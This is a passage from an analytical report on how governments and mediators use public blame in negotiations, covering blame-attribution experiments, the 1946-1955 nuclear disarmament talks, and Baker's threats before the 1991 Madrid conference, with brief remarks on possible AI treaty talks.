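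The first experiment, in 2006, had 10,400 respondents. When the president stayed out from the start, 40 percent approved, even though the invader took over its neighbour. When the president said that the United States would not tolerate an invasion and then did nothing, 25 percent approved. Approval was lower still, at 16 percent, when he broke a more precise promise that the military would protect the smaller country.

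The second experiment, in 2008, had 2,500 respondents and added versions in which the president goes to war. Approval was 24 percent for a president who promised protection and backed down, 35 percent for one who stayed out, and 55 percent for one who fought and won. A president who fought, lost more than 4,000 troops and failed to drive the invader out still got 40 percent, no less than the one who stayed out and far more than the one who backed down. Trager and Vavreck also tested versions in which the president explained that force was not in the national interest and that he would use diplomatic pressure instead, but this did not reduce the penalty for backing down.

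This supports the argument that public commitments can limit what a negotiator is able to concede. A leader who has told voters that he will never admit foreign inspectors may lose less support by giving up the treaty than by letting them in. But the respondents were judging wars rather than treaties, and a treaty gives a leader something to show for a concession. The penalties also can't be compared directly with the two-point fall after vetoes, because respondents rated a president's handling of one imaginary crisis straight after reading about it, whereas ordinary approval ratings cover everything a president does.

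The penalty for choosing peace also seems to depend on a leader's reputation. Among independents, 65 percent disapproved of a Democratic president who stayed out, but only 23 percent disapproved of a Republican who did the same. Trager and Vavreck suggest that voters expect Republicans to be more willing to fight, so when a Republican chooses peace, voters infer that peace was the sensible choice. The comparison includes only 47 people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

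Carson (2011), in *Blame Dynamics and Audience Cost Theory*, pointed out that voters punish a broken commitment only if they blame the leader for breaking it. In his survey experiment on a nationally representative sample, leaders gained little by blaming other people at home. But leaders who had made the commitment alongside other countries could blame those countries for the retreat, and voters then punished them hardly at all. Carson concluded that acting with other countries may make it easier, rather than harder, for a leader to back out, because it gives the leader more countries to blame. If this conference paper is right, voters should blame their own leaders least in large multilateral talks.

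### Blockers and bystanders

Press coverage of the European Union (EU) gives a different impression. Researchers collected 397 articles about four EU failures from eight newspapers in Germany, France, Britain and Austria. They found 574 statements in which somebody held a named political actor responsible, and sorted them by whether that actor was an individual member state or the EU and its members as a whole.

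| Kind of failure | Case | Share of blame aimed at individual states |
|---|---|---|
| The EU agreed on no policy | The Libyan crisis of 2011 | 57% |
| The EU's policy did not work | Sanctions on Russia in 2014 | 31% |
| The EU's policy did not work | Emissions trading | 14% |
| Members did not comply with EU policy | National climate plans under the Paris Agreement | 53% |

The researchers' explanation is that a state that blocks a decision is easy to identify, and the states that wanted the decision have good reason to name it. In the Libyan case, much of the criticism fell on Germany, which had abstained in the UN Security Council vote on the intervention. When a joint policy works badly, outsiders can't easily tell which government weakened it, and each can blame the compromise. The pattern held in the German, French and Austrian newspapers but not clearly in the British ones.

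This is compatible with Carson's result if blame depends on how many culprits are visible. A lone blocker stands out even among 27 governments, while any one of a dozen governments that dislike a text can escape notice among the others. Still, 43 percent of the statements about Libya blamed the EU or its members collectively, so a lone blocker does not take all the blame. The study counted accusations but did not measure whether readers believed them or whether the accused government suffered for them.

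The researchers conclude from their findings that governments that cannot agree on an effective policy have a strong incentive to agree on a symbolic one. No government then has to block a deal, the commitments are easy to keep, and when the policy achieves nothing, the organisation takes the blame. Pressure on governments that block deals may therefore lead to more agreements but not better ones.

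Laboratory experiments let researchers control who did what. Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, in *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, ran a game with 96 participants. In each round, five participants with unequal numbers of votes divided a sum of money between themselves and the rest. One of the five proposed a division and all five voted on it. The others could then cut the pay of any of the five, at no cost to themselves. They punished unfair divisions, and mainly targeted the proposer and the member with the most votes. The experiment found only weak evidence that they singled out members with the power to block a proposal. In a second experiment, participants still punished the proposer most, even when voting the proposal down would have led to an equal split.

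In other games, which have no proposer, three people choose in turn between an equal and an unequal division. In the original version (Bartling and colleagues, 2015), participants most heavily punished the person whose choice settled the outcome. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, repeated the game with 270 participants, adding a preselected option and sometimes assigning roles by school grades. In her version, the main target was the first person to choose the unequal division. If diplomacy works similarly, the first government to object would take more blame than those that join it later, and each opponent of a text would want another to speak first.

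Having somebody else make the unpopular choice might also deflect blame. *Shifting the Blame*, by Bartling and Fischbacher, reports experiments in which participants could choose a fair or an unfair division themselves or leave the choice to another person, and delegating it shifted the punishment to that person. A government could try the same by letting an ally raise its objection.

All these games concern responsibility for an unfair decision, which is closer to a bad treaty than to failed talks. In Duch and colleagues' game, a group that rejected three proposals in a row earned nothing, and the other participants could not punish anyone for the deadlock. The finding that proposers take most of the blame may therefore not hold when the proposal fails.

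### From vetoes to diplomacy

Nationality probably affects blame in diplomacy much as party does in the veto studies. Americans who already distrust China will blame it for a failed agreement almost regardless of what the draft said, and many Chinese will do the same to the United States. As in the blame model, either government then gains little from exposing the other to voters who already think badly of it. Third countries are a more promising audience. Of the studies here, only the one on EU failures comes close to measuring such an audience, by showing that Austrian and British newspapers reported criticism of Germany.

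Audiences also have less information about diplomatic negotiations than about vetoes. Anyone can read a bill, and presidents usually announce in advance what they will veto. Gilmour argues that they seldom bluff because Congress would soon stop believing them. Negotiating drafts, however, are often secret, and a government may never have said publicly what it would accept. That makes it easier for one side to stage the other's refusal, but also easier for the refusing side to dispute that account.

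The veto studies may also understate how much governments fear blame. Presidents presumably avoid the vetoes that would hurt them most, so the average fall of two points comes from vetoes whose damage they thought they could bear. Similarly, when a mediator's threat of blame works, there is no refusal to study. On the other hand, voters can remove a president, whereas foreign audiences must rely on slower and less certain penalties, such as withholding cooperation on other matters. None of these studies measures those penalties.

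No published study seems to have measured whom people blame when talks on AI fail. Polls on whether people want an AI agreement don't measure this, because someone can want a treaty and still think their own government was right to refuse the one on offer. For now, the claim that a government would suffer politically for blocking an AI agreement rests on analogies with vetoes, military threats and the EU. Researchers could test it directly with a fairly simple experiment, describing the same failed talks to people in several countries and varying which government wrote the draft, which refused it, and whether the government that wrote it had expected the refusal.

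## Nuclear disarmament talks, 1946 to 1955

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up on certain terms. The Soviet Union refused the terms and offered its own, which the United States refused. The two governments repeated much the same exchange for the next nine years, and in 1962 two American political scientists argued that both had written their plans to be refused. Enough private records, mostly American, are now open to check their claim.

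### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

The American plan began as a March 1946 report named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who chaired its panel of advisers. According to an encyclopedia article, *Baruch Plan*, the report proposed that an international authority own nuclear technology and promote its peaceful uses, but did not propose to outlaw nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a revised version to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

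Baruch's speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. The Authority would manage every plant able to make dangerous quantities of bomb material, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. Governments could run research reactors and other fairly harmless projects under licence. Baruch argued that giving the Authority the sole right to run dangerous plants would make inspection easier, because inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to establish what it was for.

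The treaty would also fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for these offences because he thought there would be no time for long discussion. Another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only 12 months if it seized a working plant, or less if it had prepared in secret.

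The United States would disarm last, after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its remaining know-how. The speech set no dates for these steps.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a convention that reversed the order. Its members would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the convention taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Members would have six months to pass laws against violations, and a committee would work out methods of control. At a closed meeting on 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points out that the body created under that plan would have decided by majority vote, and that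 the United States had the majority.

Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year, although the Soviet Union was not close to agreeing. Ten members of the Commission approved a report based on his plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote put most of the Commission on record as supporting the American position, but it couldn't produce a treaty, because the Soviet Union could veto the report in the Security Council. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered to accept inspections, mainly of plants that governments declared. It still refused international ownership, and the majority thought the inspectors would miss undeclared plants. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in November 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

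### Looking for the jokers

John Spanier and Joseph Nogee, in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), explained this record as gamesmanship. They argued that each side filled its plans with popular proposals and added a "joker", a clause it knew the other side could not accept. When the other side refused, the proposing side could accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. This is close to the model of proposals made to be refused, though Spanier and Nogee thought both sides were doing it at the same time.

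A clause is a joker only if the other side can't accept it and it is worth little to the side proposing it except as a cause of refusal. The first condition isn't enough, because every failed negotiation contains clauses that one side can't accept. The test for each suspected joker, as for the conditions attached to AI proposals, is what the proposing side would have lost by dropping it.

The best American candidate is the clause on the veto. Acheson later wrote that the language about swift punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent the Russians from accepting one. If a great power seized a plant and began making bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a veto in the Security Council would hardly stop them. The United States could therefore have dropped the clause without losing much. But Baruch seems to have believed in it. He told the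 Commission that punishment lay at the heart of the security system, and that it would be a deception not to say so.

Dropping the clause would probably not have produced a treaty either, because the Soviet Union objected just as firmly to international ownership. Ownership mattered a great deal to the Americans because, without it, inspectors would have had to detect secret misuse inside plants that governments were entitled to run. The clause that let the United States disarm last mattered even more, since it protected the American monopoly until the controls had been shown to work.

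The main Soviet candidate is the demand that prohibition come first. The United States could not accept it, but Moscow had every reason to hope that it would, because acceptance would have ended the American monopoly without requiring anything of the Soviet Union that anyone could check. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* describes this as a long-standing pattern in which Russian governments called for bans on weapons they did not yet have, while American governments preferred to freeze a balance that favoured them. Such demands are one-sided, but a government that makes one usually wants it accepted.

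There is a strong case that both sides were sincere, because each had reason to fear that the arrangement would collapse halfway. Under Baruch's plan, foreign officials would have surveyed Soviet uranium and learned where the important plants were while the United States still had its bombs. If the treaty then failed, the Soviet Union could not have recovered its secrecy, which was one of its main defences against an air attack. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them, and it would have faced the larger Soviet army without them. Each government was asking the other to take an irreversible step first, so even governments with no interest in propaganda could have proposed the same plans and refused them for the same reasons.

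Soviet documents do little to settle the question of motive. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's collection of them, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely. Its introduction says they did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. That would fit a government using the talks for propaganda, but also one that wanted to build its own bomb and needed a respectable reason to refuse.

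### The Soviet move of May 1955

Neither 1946 plan shows what its author would have done if the other side had accepted it. In 1955 the Soviet Union came close to accepting several Western proposals, so that year is a better test.

By then the talks had moved to a subcommittee of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. It met in private, but its members knew the record would eventually become public. In June 1954 Britain and France had proposed to reduce armies and abolish nuclear weapons in linked stages. Moscow first rejected the idea, then in September accepted it as a basis for negotiation. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe the Soviet position as oscillating after that. In February 1955 Moscow went back to demanding the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, and in March it returned to the Anglo-French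 plan.

On 10 May it went much further. The table follows Clemens and Griffiths' comparison of the two sides' positions.

| Subject | Western position | Soviet position before 10 May | Soviet position on 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of armies | Ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 for Britain and France | A cut of one third for all five | Accepts the ceilings |
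| Elimination of nuclear weapons | At the end of the cuts in conventional forces; Britain and France later offered to start three-quarters of the way through | At the halfway point | Accepts the three-quarters offer |
| Control body | One body with growing powers | A temporary body, then a permanent one | Accepts one body |
| Moving to the next stage | Only after the inspectors report | On a fixed timetable | Little change |
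| Inspectors' access | Any site they need to see | Only sites listed as subject to control | Little change |

Moscow also became the first great power to propose a ban on nuclear tests, and it suggested stationing observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against surprise attack. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said that "the whole thing looks too good to be true".

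The proposal had serious gaps. It left the punishment of violators to the Security Council, where the veto still applied, and it called for the closure of all foreign military bases by 1957. The demand about bases looks like a joker, a clause included to make the other side refuse, because the American alliances depended on those bases. But in July, when the heads of government met in Geneva, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, presented a version without it. He could evidently do without the clause, since he dropped it without waiting for a refusal. The new version had a different problem, because it limited the armies of smaller states to 200,000 men when NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000.

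The proposal of 10 May also said openly that a government could make atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret without any inspector being able to find them. Western governments had been saying this for years. It was an odd admission in a plan for complete nuclear disarmament, and it supported the argument the Americans were about to make.

### The American reservation

The Western members adjourned the subcommittee on 18 May until after the Geneva summit, over Soviet objections. On 6 September Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, announced that the United States was placing a reservation on all the positions it had taken before the summit. Twelve days earlier, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955*, he had warned Soviet diplomats that the old positions were "reserved and inactive", neither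 withdrawn nor reaffirmed, until the government had studied what inspection could achieve.

According to the public record, the United States withdrew its offer just as the other side was accepting it, which is one sign of a proposal made to be refused. The private record shows that the United States had changed its mind before the other side accepted.

On 4 January, four months before the Soviet move, senior officials discussed a Defense Department report arguing that disarmament would not serve American security for the foreseeable future. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955*, Major General Loper of the Defense Department said that nobody could fully account for the bomb material that countries had already produced. A government could hide some of it, and a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons would then disarm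 only the governments that complied. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, agreed that complete nuclear disarmament was technically impossible to verify.

Eisenhower had come to the same view by 10 February. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that he would have agreed to abolish nuclear weapons at once if someone could show him a foolproof system, but no longer believed one was possible. The Council decided to appoint someone to review the whole policy, and the job went to Stassen. American diplomats were to keep supporting the existing positions until he reported. The department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows that on 26 May, a little over two weeks after the Soviet move, Stassen recommended that the United States stop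 proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons.

So the Soviet concessions did not cause the American retreat, though they made it embarrassing. In March 1955 the United States had joined its allies in proposing the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, a month after its president had privately stopped believing that this could be done safely. As long as Moscow refused, the United States would not have to carry out the proposal.

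Hidden stockpiles explain only part of the reservation, which also covered cuts in conventional forces. Officials had another reason to avoid those cuts. At dinner on 30 December, Stassen told John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, that his group now thought any substantial disarmament would be against American interests, because the Soviet Union could rearm faster. Dulles replied, by his own account in *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the Secretary of State* (1955), that the United States would soon have to stop "pretending that we were for reduction of armament" and finding excuses for delay.

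The British government gave a more straightforward defence of the Western position. According to Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament, Foreign Secretary Harold Macmillan told the Commons in November that the Western offers had always depended on effective control, and that Moscow had not agreed to it. The last two rows of the table show that he was right. But if access for inspectors had been the only obstacle, the natural response in May would have been to welcome the new ceilings and bargain over access, rather than adjourn the talks as the Western members did.

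One of Loper's arguments in January also looks weaker in hindsight. He said that Moscow could show its good intentions more easily outside disarmament, for instance by agreeing to a treaty on Austria. After several such agreements, he said, disarmament would follow almost automatically. The Soviet Union signed the Austrian treaty on 15 May. Austria was only one item on his list, but by the end of the year Stassen's group was advising against any substantial disarmament.

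### How much the wish to blame explains

American and British officials discussed proposals designed to be refused. At the January meeting, Gerard Smith of the State Department asked whether the group supported a plan designed to be as unacceptable as possible to the Soviet Union, which he took to be the idea in Loper's paper. The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, said he "would not buy such an approach". Dulles said he assumed that everyone sincerely wanted to find an effective plan, and Loper denied that he had meant an insincere one. Nobody present defended the idea, though the presence of a note-taker may well have affected what they said.

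The British made a more blatant suggestion in October 1954. According to an American government chronology in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, a British diplomat speaking for Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the Americans that they could propose a pause in nuclear tests "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage". Smith advised against it, and Dulles agreed. Seven months later Moscow itself proposed a test ban, so the risk of acceptance might have been quite high.

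More often, officials saw blame as a useful by-product. Strauss recommended his agency's plan partly because a Soviet refusal would put "the onus for failing to make progress" on Moscow. He also valued the plan's terms, which required full disclosure and verification before the United States cut any nuclear weapons.

The same mixture appears in the American proposal that came out of the Geneva summit. Under the plan, known as Open Skies, Eisenhower suggested that the two countries exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, immediately told him that it was mainly propaganda, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). In August, Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, urged Stassen to get the General Assembly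 behind the plan, so that countries could ignore it "only at the price of world condemnation" (*Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, 1955). But Lodge expected this pressure to bring the Soviet Union to agree. The United States also had much to gain from Soviet agreement, since it knew far less about Soviet territory than Moscow knew about America. Open Skies therefore fails the test for a joker, even though Moscow refused it.

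The reservation is hard to explain as an attempt to blame Moscow, because it gave other countries a reason to blame Washington. In another *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, written after the Assembly's December vote, Lodge called the reservation clumsy and "so damaging to us in its cold war effects", and told Stassen that he should have the authority to lift it. Lodge had limited the damage by adding other countries' ideas, including some Soviet ones, to the Western resolution. He wrote that these additions made the text longer but were harmless and won many votes. The resolution passed by 56 votes to 7. United Nations records show that the delegate of Yugoslavia, which belonged to neither bloc, was not satisfied with the technical explanation and said that political considerations, as well as the difficulty of finding hidden stockpiles, had held up progress.

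*The Politics of Disarmament* was therefore right that both governments wrote for an audience, but the American documents do not support its claim about jokers. In 1955 there was probably no agreement zone on abolishing nuclear weapons, because both governments had said that inspectors could not find hidden bombs, and neither would trust the other without inspectors. There may have been a zone on conventional forces and nuclear tests, but nobody found out, because the American government had largely decided it did not want deep cuts and Moscow never had to show how much access it would allow.

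Fear of blame did affect the talks, though not in the way the blame model describes. Without an audience, the American government would probably have offered Moscow less in 1955, rather than a treaty Moscow could sign. Dulles told the January meeting that the government could not simply call the problem insoluble, because the world would conclude that it wanted to keep nuclear superiority or even start a war. Because of this audience, the United States kept negotiating and making offers it no longer believed in.

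That verdict is fairly secure for the Americans in 1955 and weaker for 1946. The 1946 veto clause still looks more useful as a cause of refusal than as a safeguard. For the Soviet Union, the verdict is little more than a guess. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), which argues that states often use such talks to pursue an advantage over their rivals, notes how few Soviet documents historians have. If Moscow made its May proposal expecting the West to back away from it, that proposal may be the best example from these years of one made to be refused.

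## The Madrid peace conference of 1991: threatening blame to get a deal

In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, used fear of blame to get talks started, the same fear that in 1955 had kept the American government in talks it no longer believed in. He wanted Israel, Syria and the Palestinians to attend a peace conference, and he warned each party that he would publicly blame it if it kept the conference from meeting. He called this leaving a dead cat on the party's doorstep, and later wrote that "some days this felt like the only leverage I had."

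Siniver (2022) argues in *The Power to Blame as a Source of Leverage* that earlier lists of the ways mediators pressure parties left out the threat of blame. The closest item on those lists was the threat to end the mediation. A mediator who threatens blame also says whose fault the failure will be.

### From refusal to attendance

Baker made eight trips to the Middle East between March and October 1991, starting just after the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait ended. Daniel Kurtzer, a member of his team, recalls that Baker thought nobody was ready to settle the conflict, so he worked only on arranging talks. Arab governments wanted an international conference, while Israel wanted direct talks with each neighbour. Israel also refused to sit with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which the Palestinians regarded as their only legitimate representative. Baker proposed a conference that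 would lead to direct talks.

He put this in writing to all the parties in June. The Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, both said no. Baker told his staff he would not accept that answer, and they spent the summer dealing with objections. Shamir and Assad often repeated a question word for word in the hope of a different reply. Baker offered each party a letter of assurances about American policy but refused to keep any letter secret from the others.

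Baker also made threats, which Siniver collects mostly from memoirs. When Assad went back on something he had agreed to, Baker slammed his portfolio shut and said they could not do business together. He reminded Assad that the invitation came from the United States and would go out even if Syria objected. He repeatedly called Assad the main obstacle to progress in the press, and the Syrian foreign minister pleaded with Baker's aide Dennis Ross never to say such things about Syria again.

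Baker told Shamir he was getting no cooperation and was not inclined to come back. On the way to the airport, Baker told Ross he was going to leave the dead cat on Shamir's doorstep. In May he had complained to a congressional subcommittee that nothing made his job harder than finding a new Israeli settlement each time he arrived.

Baker warned the Palestinians that they did not want a press story saying the cat had died on their doorstep. When they raised new reservations on the eve of the conference, he told them that "with you people, the souk never closes" and wished them a nice life. According to Ross, they gave in immediately. Hanan Ashrawi, a member of the Palestinian delegation, remembered Baker shouting at her over the phone about a late Syrian demand, saying he was flying home that evening, and hanging up. She told the other Arab delegates, who believed him and urged Syria to accept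 a compromise.

| Party | What it conceded | What it held on to |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | Direct talks with Israel, the first since 1949 | An international conference before the direct talks |
| Israel | Attendance at an international conference, and talks with a Palestinian delegation | No official PLO representatives, and no halt to settlement building |
| Palestinians | A delegation of their own, since they came as part of Jordan's, and official PLO representation | A place at the table, for the first time |

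On 18 October, nobody had yet agreed unconditionally. Kurtzer urged Baker to go ahead anyway, and that afternoon Baker announced that the conference would meet in Madrid. His team told the parties the order of speeches and the shape of the table, without negotiating either. The conference opened on 30 October.

All these concessions concerned the form of the talks. A government that came to Madrid could still refuse everything there, so coming committed it to much less than signing a peace treaty would have. Everyone would also have noticed if it had stayed away. The threat of blame may be far weaker when avoiding blame means giving up territory. Kurtzer thinks an attempt to end the whole conflict in 1991 would probably never have got started.

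### Why the parties believed Baker

The United States had just led a coalition of 28 states to victory over Iraq, and Syria, the PLO and Israel all needed its goodwill. Syria could no longer count on Soviet money and arms. The PLO had backed Iraq in the war, so Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had stopped paying it, and it was close to bankruptcy. Israel wanted the United States to guarantee $10 billion in loans for resettling Jewish immigrants from the Soviet Union.

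President George H. W. Bush would guarantee the loans only if Israel did not settle the immigrants in the occupied territories. Shamir refused the condition and appealed to Congress, which sided with Bush. After that, Shamir could hardly expect American politicians to protect him if Baker blamed him for a failed conference. Baker was also an old friend of Bush, and everyone he met knew that he spoke for the president.

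These facts make the threat believable, but they also make its effect hard to isolate. For each party, the United States was both the mediator and the most important audience for any blame. A party that Baker blamed also risked losing loans, aid or protection, and may have given way more from fear of those losses than of bad publicity.

Publicity itself may have mattered. Siniver writes that Shamir knew Israel could not appear more intransigent than the Arabs. If so, each party that accepted strengthened the threat of blame against those that had not, because a lone holdout is easy to name. Press coverage of the European Union's failures also suggests this.

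### Three conditions and two failures

According to Siniver, a threat of blame works under three conditions. The mediator must use it as a last resort, so that the target knows there is nothing more to gain by bargaining. The target must believe that the mediator is willing and able to carry out the threat, and a biased mediator can be as convincing as an impartial one. The target must also be too weak at home or abroad to withstand the blame. Siniver adds that the mediator should threaten only one party at a time, because a mediator who blames everyone looks desperate.

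Siniver finds all three conditions in Baker's diplomacy and none in two later attempts. In spring 2009, less than three months after taking office, Barack Obama publicly criticised Israel and called for an immediate stop to settlement building. The Palestinians were not then demanding a freeze as a condition for talks. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had just won an election, and he gained support at home by standing up to Obama.

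In his first term, Donald Trump publicly blamed the Palestinians for refusing to negotiate and for taking American aid without giving anything in return. They then rejected his mediation altogether. In 2018, after he had cut their aid, their chief negotiator, Saeb Erekat, said that if the aim was "to put us in a position where we have nothing to lose", the Americans had succeeded. Trump had already imposed the penalties, so he could no longer use the threat of them to get the Palestinians to negotiate.

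These failures are a weaker test than they look. Siniver defines the power to blame as a last-resort threat to name the party responsible for the looming failure of talks. No talks were about to fail in 2009 or 2018, so by his definition neither president was using this power. They were only criticising one side in public. The first condition is therefore part of the definition.

Baker also criticized Israel publicly early on. In May 1989, four months into the job, he called on Israel to give up the "unrealistic vision of Greater Israel". Among the threats that led to Madrid, Siniver includes Baker's remark to Congress that the Israelis should call the White House when they were serious about peace, for which he gave the telephone number. But Baker said that in June 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait, during an earlier attempt at mediation that was already deadlocked. Early public criticism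 evidently didn't ruin Baker's later chances, although Siniver thinks it ruined Obama's.

The condition about weakness is also hard to apply. Siniver says the growing popularity of Hamas, the PLO's Islamist rival, helped make the PLO vulnerable to pressure in 1991. In Trump's case, he cites the same rivalry as a reason the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, could not give way. Both may be true, since a leader with strong rivals at home can be desperate for foreign support and also afraid to concede anything. But then weakness does not predict how he will respond. One would have to know whether blame from abroad would hurt him more than a concession would hurt him at home, which is almost the same as knowing how he will respond.

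Siniver calls his later cases confirmatory, and he chose them because Obama and Trump differed in almost everything except the result. All three conditions were present in the success and absent from both failures, so nobody can tell which of them matters. All the cases also come from one conflict and one mediating country. A better test would include a mediator who met every condition and still failed, or one who started similar talks without threatening anybody. Among the few other cases Siniver mentions in passing is Kofi Annan, the United Nations envoy to Syria in 2012, who blamed the government, the opposition and the Security Council and had to give up, which fits the advice to target one party at a time. The cases do establish that Baker made such threats and that some of the people he threatened took them seriously. Ashrawi's testimony is the most valuable evidence, because she had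 no reason to flatter Baker.

### The accounts of Camp David

In 2000 President Bill Clinton brought the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, and the PLO leader, Yasser Arafat, to Camp David for a summit, which failed. The American and Israeli governments immediately blamed Arafat. They said he had turned down the most generous offer any Israeli prime minister had ever made, and had then instigated a violent uprising to distract from his opposition to peace. Critics replied that the American and Israeli teams had colluded throughout the talks and that the offer was unjust. According to Siniver, later accounts blame all three parties to varying degrees.

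In the first account, Arafat would have refused any deal. If the critics are right about the offer, it may have lain outside the agreement zone, and his refusal is weak evidence about what else he would have signed. Neither account shows that Barak wanted a refusal. The generosity of the offer doesn't settle whether he did, because an offer can go further than any before it and still fall short of what the other side will accept.

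Camp David is an imperfect test of Siniver's conditions because Arafat was blamed after the summit had collapsed, when blame could no longer change his answer. But it does show a weakness in the method. A threat of blame gives the target a reason to concede only if a concession it can tolerate will spare it the blame. If Arafat thought the mediator was working with Israel, he could reasonably have expected to be blamed unless he accepted Israel's terms.

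### A mediator with no power of its own

Most mediators cannot withhold $10 billion. In *The Ball Is in Your Court*, an unpublished 2006 manuscript that Siniver describes, the political scientist Andrew Kydd considered a mediator who can neither reward nor punish the parties. Such a mediator's blame matters only if some other powerful audience is watching and the parties want to look accommodating to that audience. Talks on AI are more likely to have this kind of mediator, since few outsiders could reward or punish both the United States and China.

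*When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) shows in a general model that a mediator who only passes on information achieves nothing that the parties could not achieve by talking directly, because they have the same reasons to lie to the mediator as to each other. A mediator who assigns blame adds something by also informing the audience.

In the blame model, the audience learns nothing about the government that writes the offer. A mediator who had heard both sides in private could fill that gap by announcing that this government had passed up a treaty the other would have signed. The risk of such an announcement might discourage governments from making proposals designed to be refused.

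However, the audience would have to believe the mediator. Kydd's models deal with what mediators tell the parties, but they raise a similar problem. Kydd argues in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator who only wants to avoid conflict will tell each side that its opponent is determined to fight, whether or not this is true, so neither side will believe the mediator. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), Kydd finds that in a single round, a mediator with no commitment to honesty is credible only if it cares about the issue, has moderate preferences and is not too averse to conflict. A mediator who wants a deal above all has a similar reason to blame whichever party is easier to move, even if the other is more at fault. Siniver accepts that a mediator may blame one party when both are equally intransigent, and that doing so also draws attention away from the mediator's own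 failings.

A mediator that assigns blame can also lose access to the parties. Guidance quoted by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2018) advises international mediators to "avoid association with punitive measures" in order to stay impartial, though it also credits sanctions with helping to bring the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to the Dayton talks on Bosnia in 1995. A powerful mediator can survive a reputation for bias, but one without power needs a reputation for fairness to be admitted to the talks and believed outside them, and may lose it the first time it blames one side.

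China's mediation over North Korea's nuclear programme is fairly close to Kydd's variant. China had much more influence over North Korea than over the United States. After the first round of six-party talks in Beijing in 2003, a senior Chinese official said publicly that American policy was the main problem, according to Dawn's *China blames US for talks failure*. Siniver, citing Kydd's manuscript, lists China's mediation in 2005 as another use of blame. The parties reached an agreement that September, but it soon broke down, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon the next year.

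### American dominance as the rival explanation

Kurtzer explains Madrid without mentioning the threat of blame. He describes almost perfect conditions for American diplomacy. The Soviet Union was about to collapse, but as co-sponsor it still helped bring in its former clients. Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia had just fought alongside the United States against Iraq, another Arab state. The PLO had backed Iraq, which gave the United States an opening to hold a conference without it. On this view, the parties came because they could not risk offending the only remaining superpower.

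His silence about Baker's dead-cat threats is only weak evidence that they were unimportant. He wrote his essay in 2026 to draw lessons for current negotiators, and he urges them to study their own conduct rather than blame the other side. Aaron Miller, another of Baker's advisers, called the tactic one of Baker's main tools.

The timing shows that neither American power nor public criticism was enough to bring Shamir and Assad to the conference immediately. Baker publicly blamed Israel in 1990, before the United States had its new standing in the region, and no conference followed. By June 1991 the United States had that standing and Baker had again criticised Israel before Congress, but both leaders still refused.

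Between June and October, Baker's team answered the objections and offered the letters of assurance, while Baker went on making threats. Assad also travelled around Syria explaining himself to party members and youth groups, which Kurtzer took as a sign that even a dictator had to prepare his public for talks with Israel. Kurtzer also says that the parties seemed close to a decision by September, before Shamir asked for the loan guarantees. If he is right, the loan dispute cannot have first persuaded Shamir, though it may have kept him from turning back.

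Many of the best-documented threats of blame were also threats to leave. When Baker told the Palestinians to have a nice life, or said he was flying home, he was threatening to end the mediation, which Siniver treats as a separate kind of pressure. The two threats overlapped in practice, because everyone would have known whose demand had made him leave. But a party might have given way because it feared losing a conference it wanted, rather than because it feared blame.

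American dominance therefore probably explains most of the parties' willingness to come. It also made Baker's blame worth fearing, so the two explanations conflict less than they seem to. The threats had their clearest effects in the last days, when the Palestinians dropped a demand and the other Arab delegates pressed Syria to compromise. By then the parties had largely decided to attend, and fear of blame helped keep a late quarrel over terms from wrecking a conference they already preferred to none.

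## The Copenhagen climate summit of 2009

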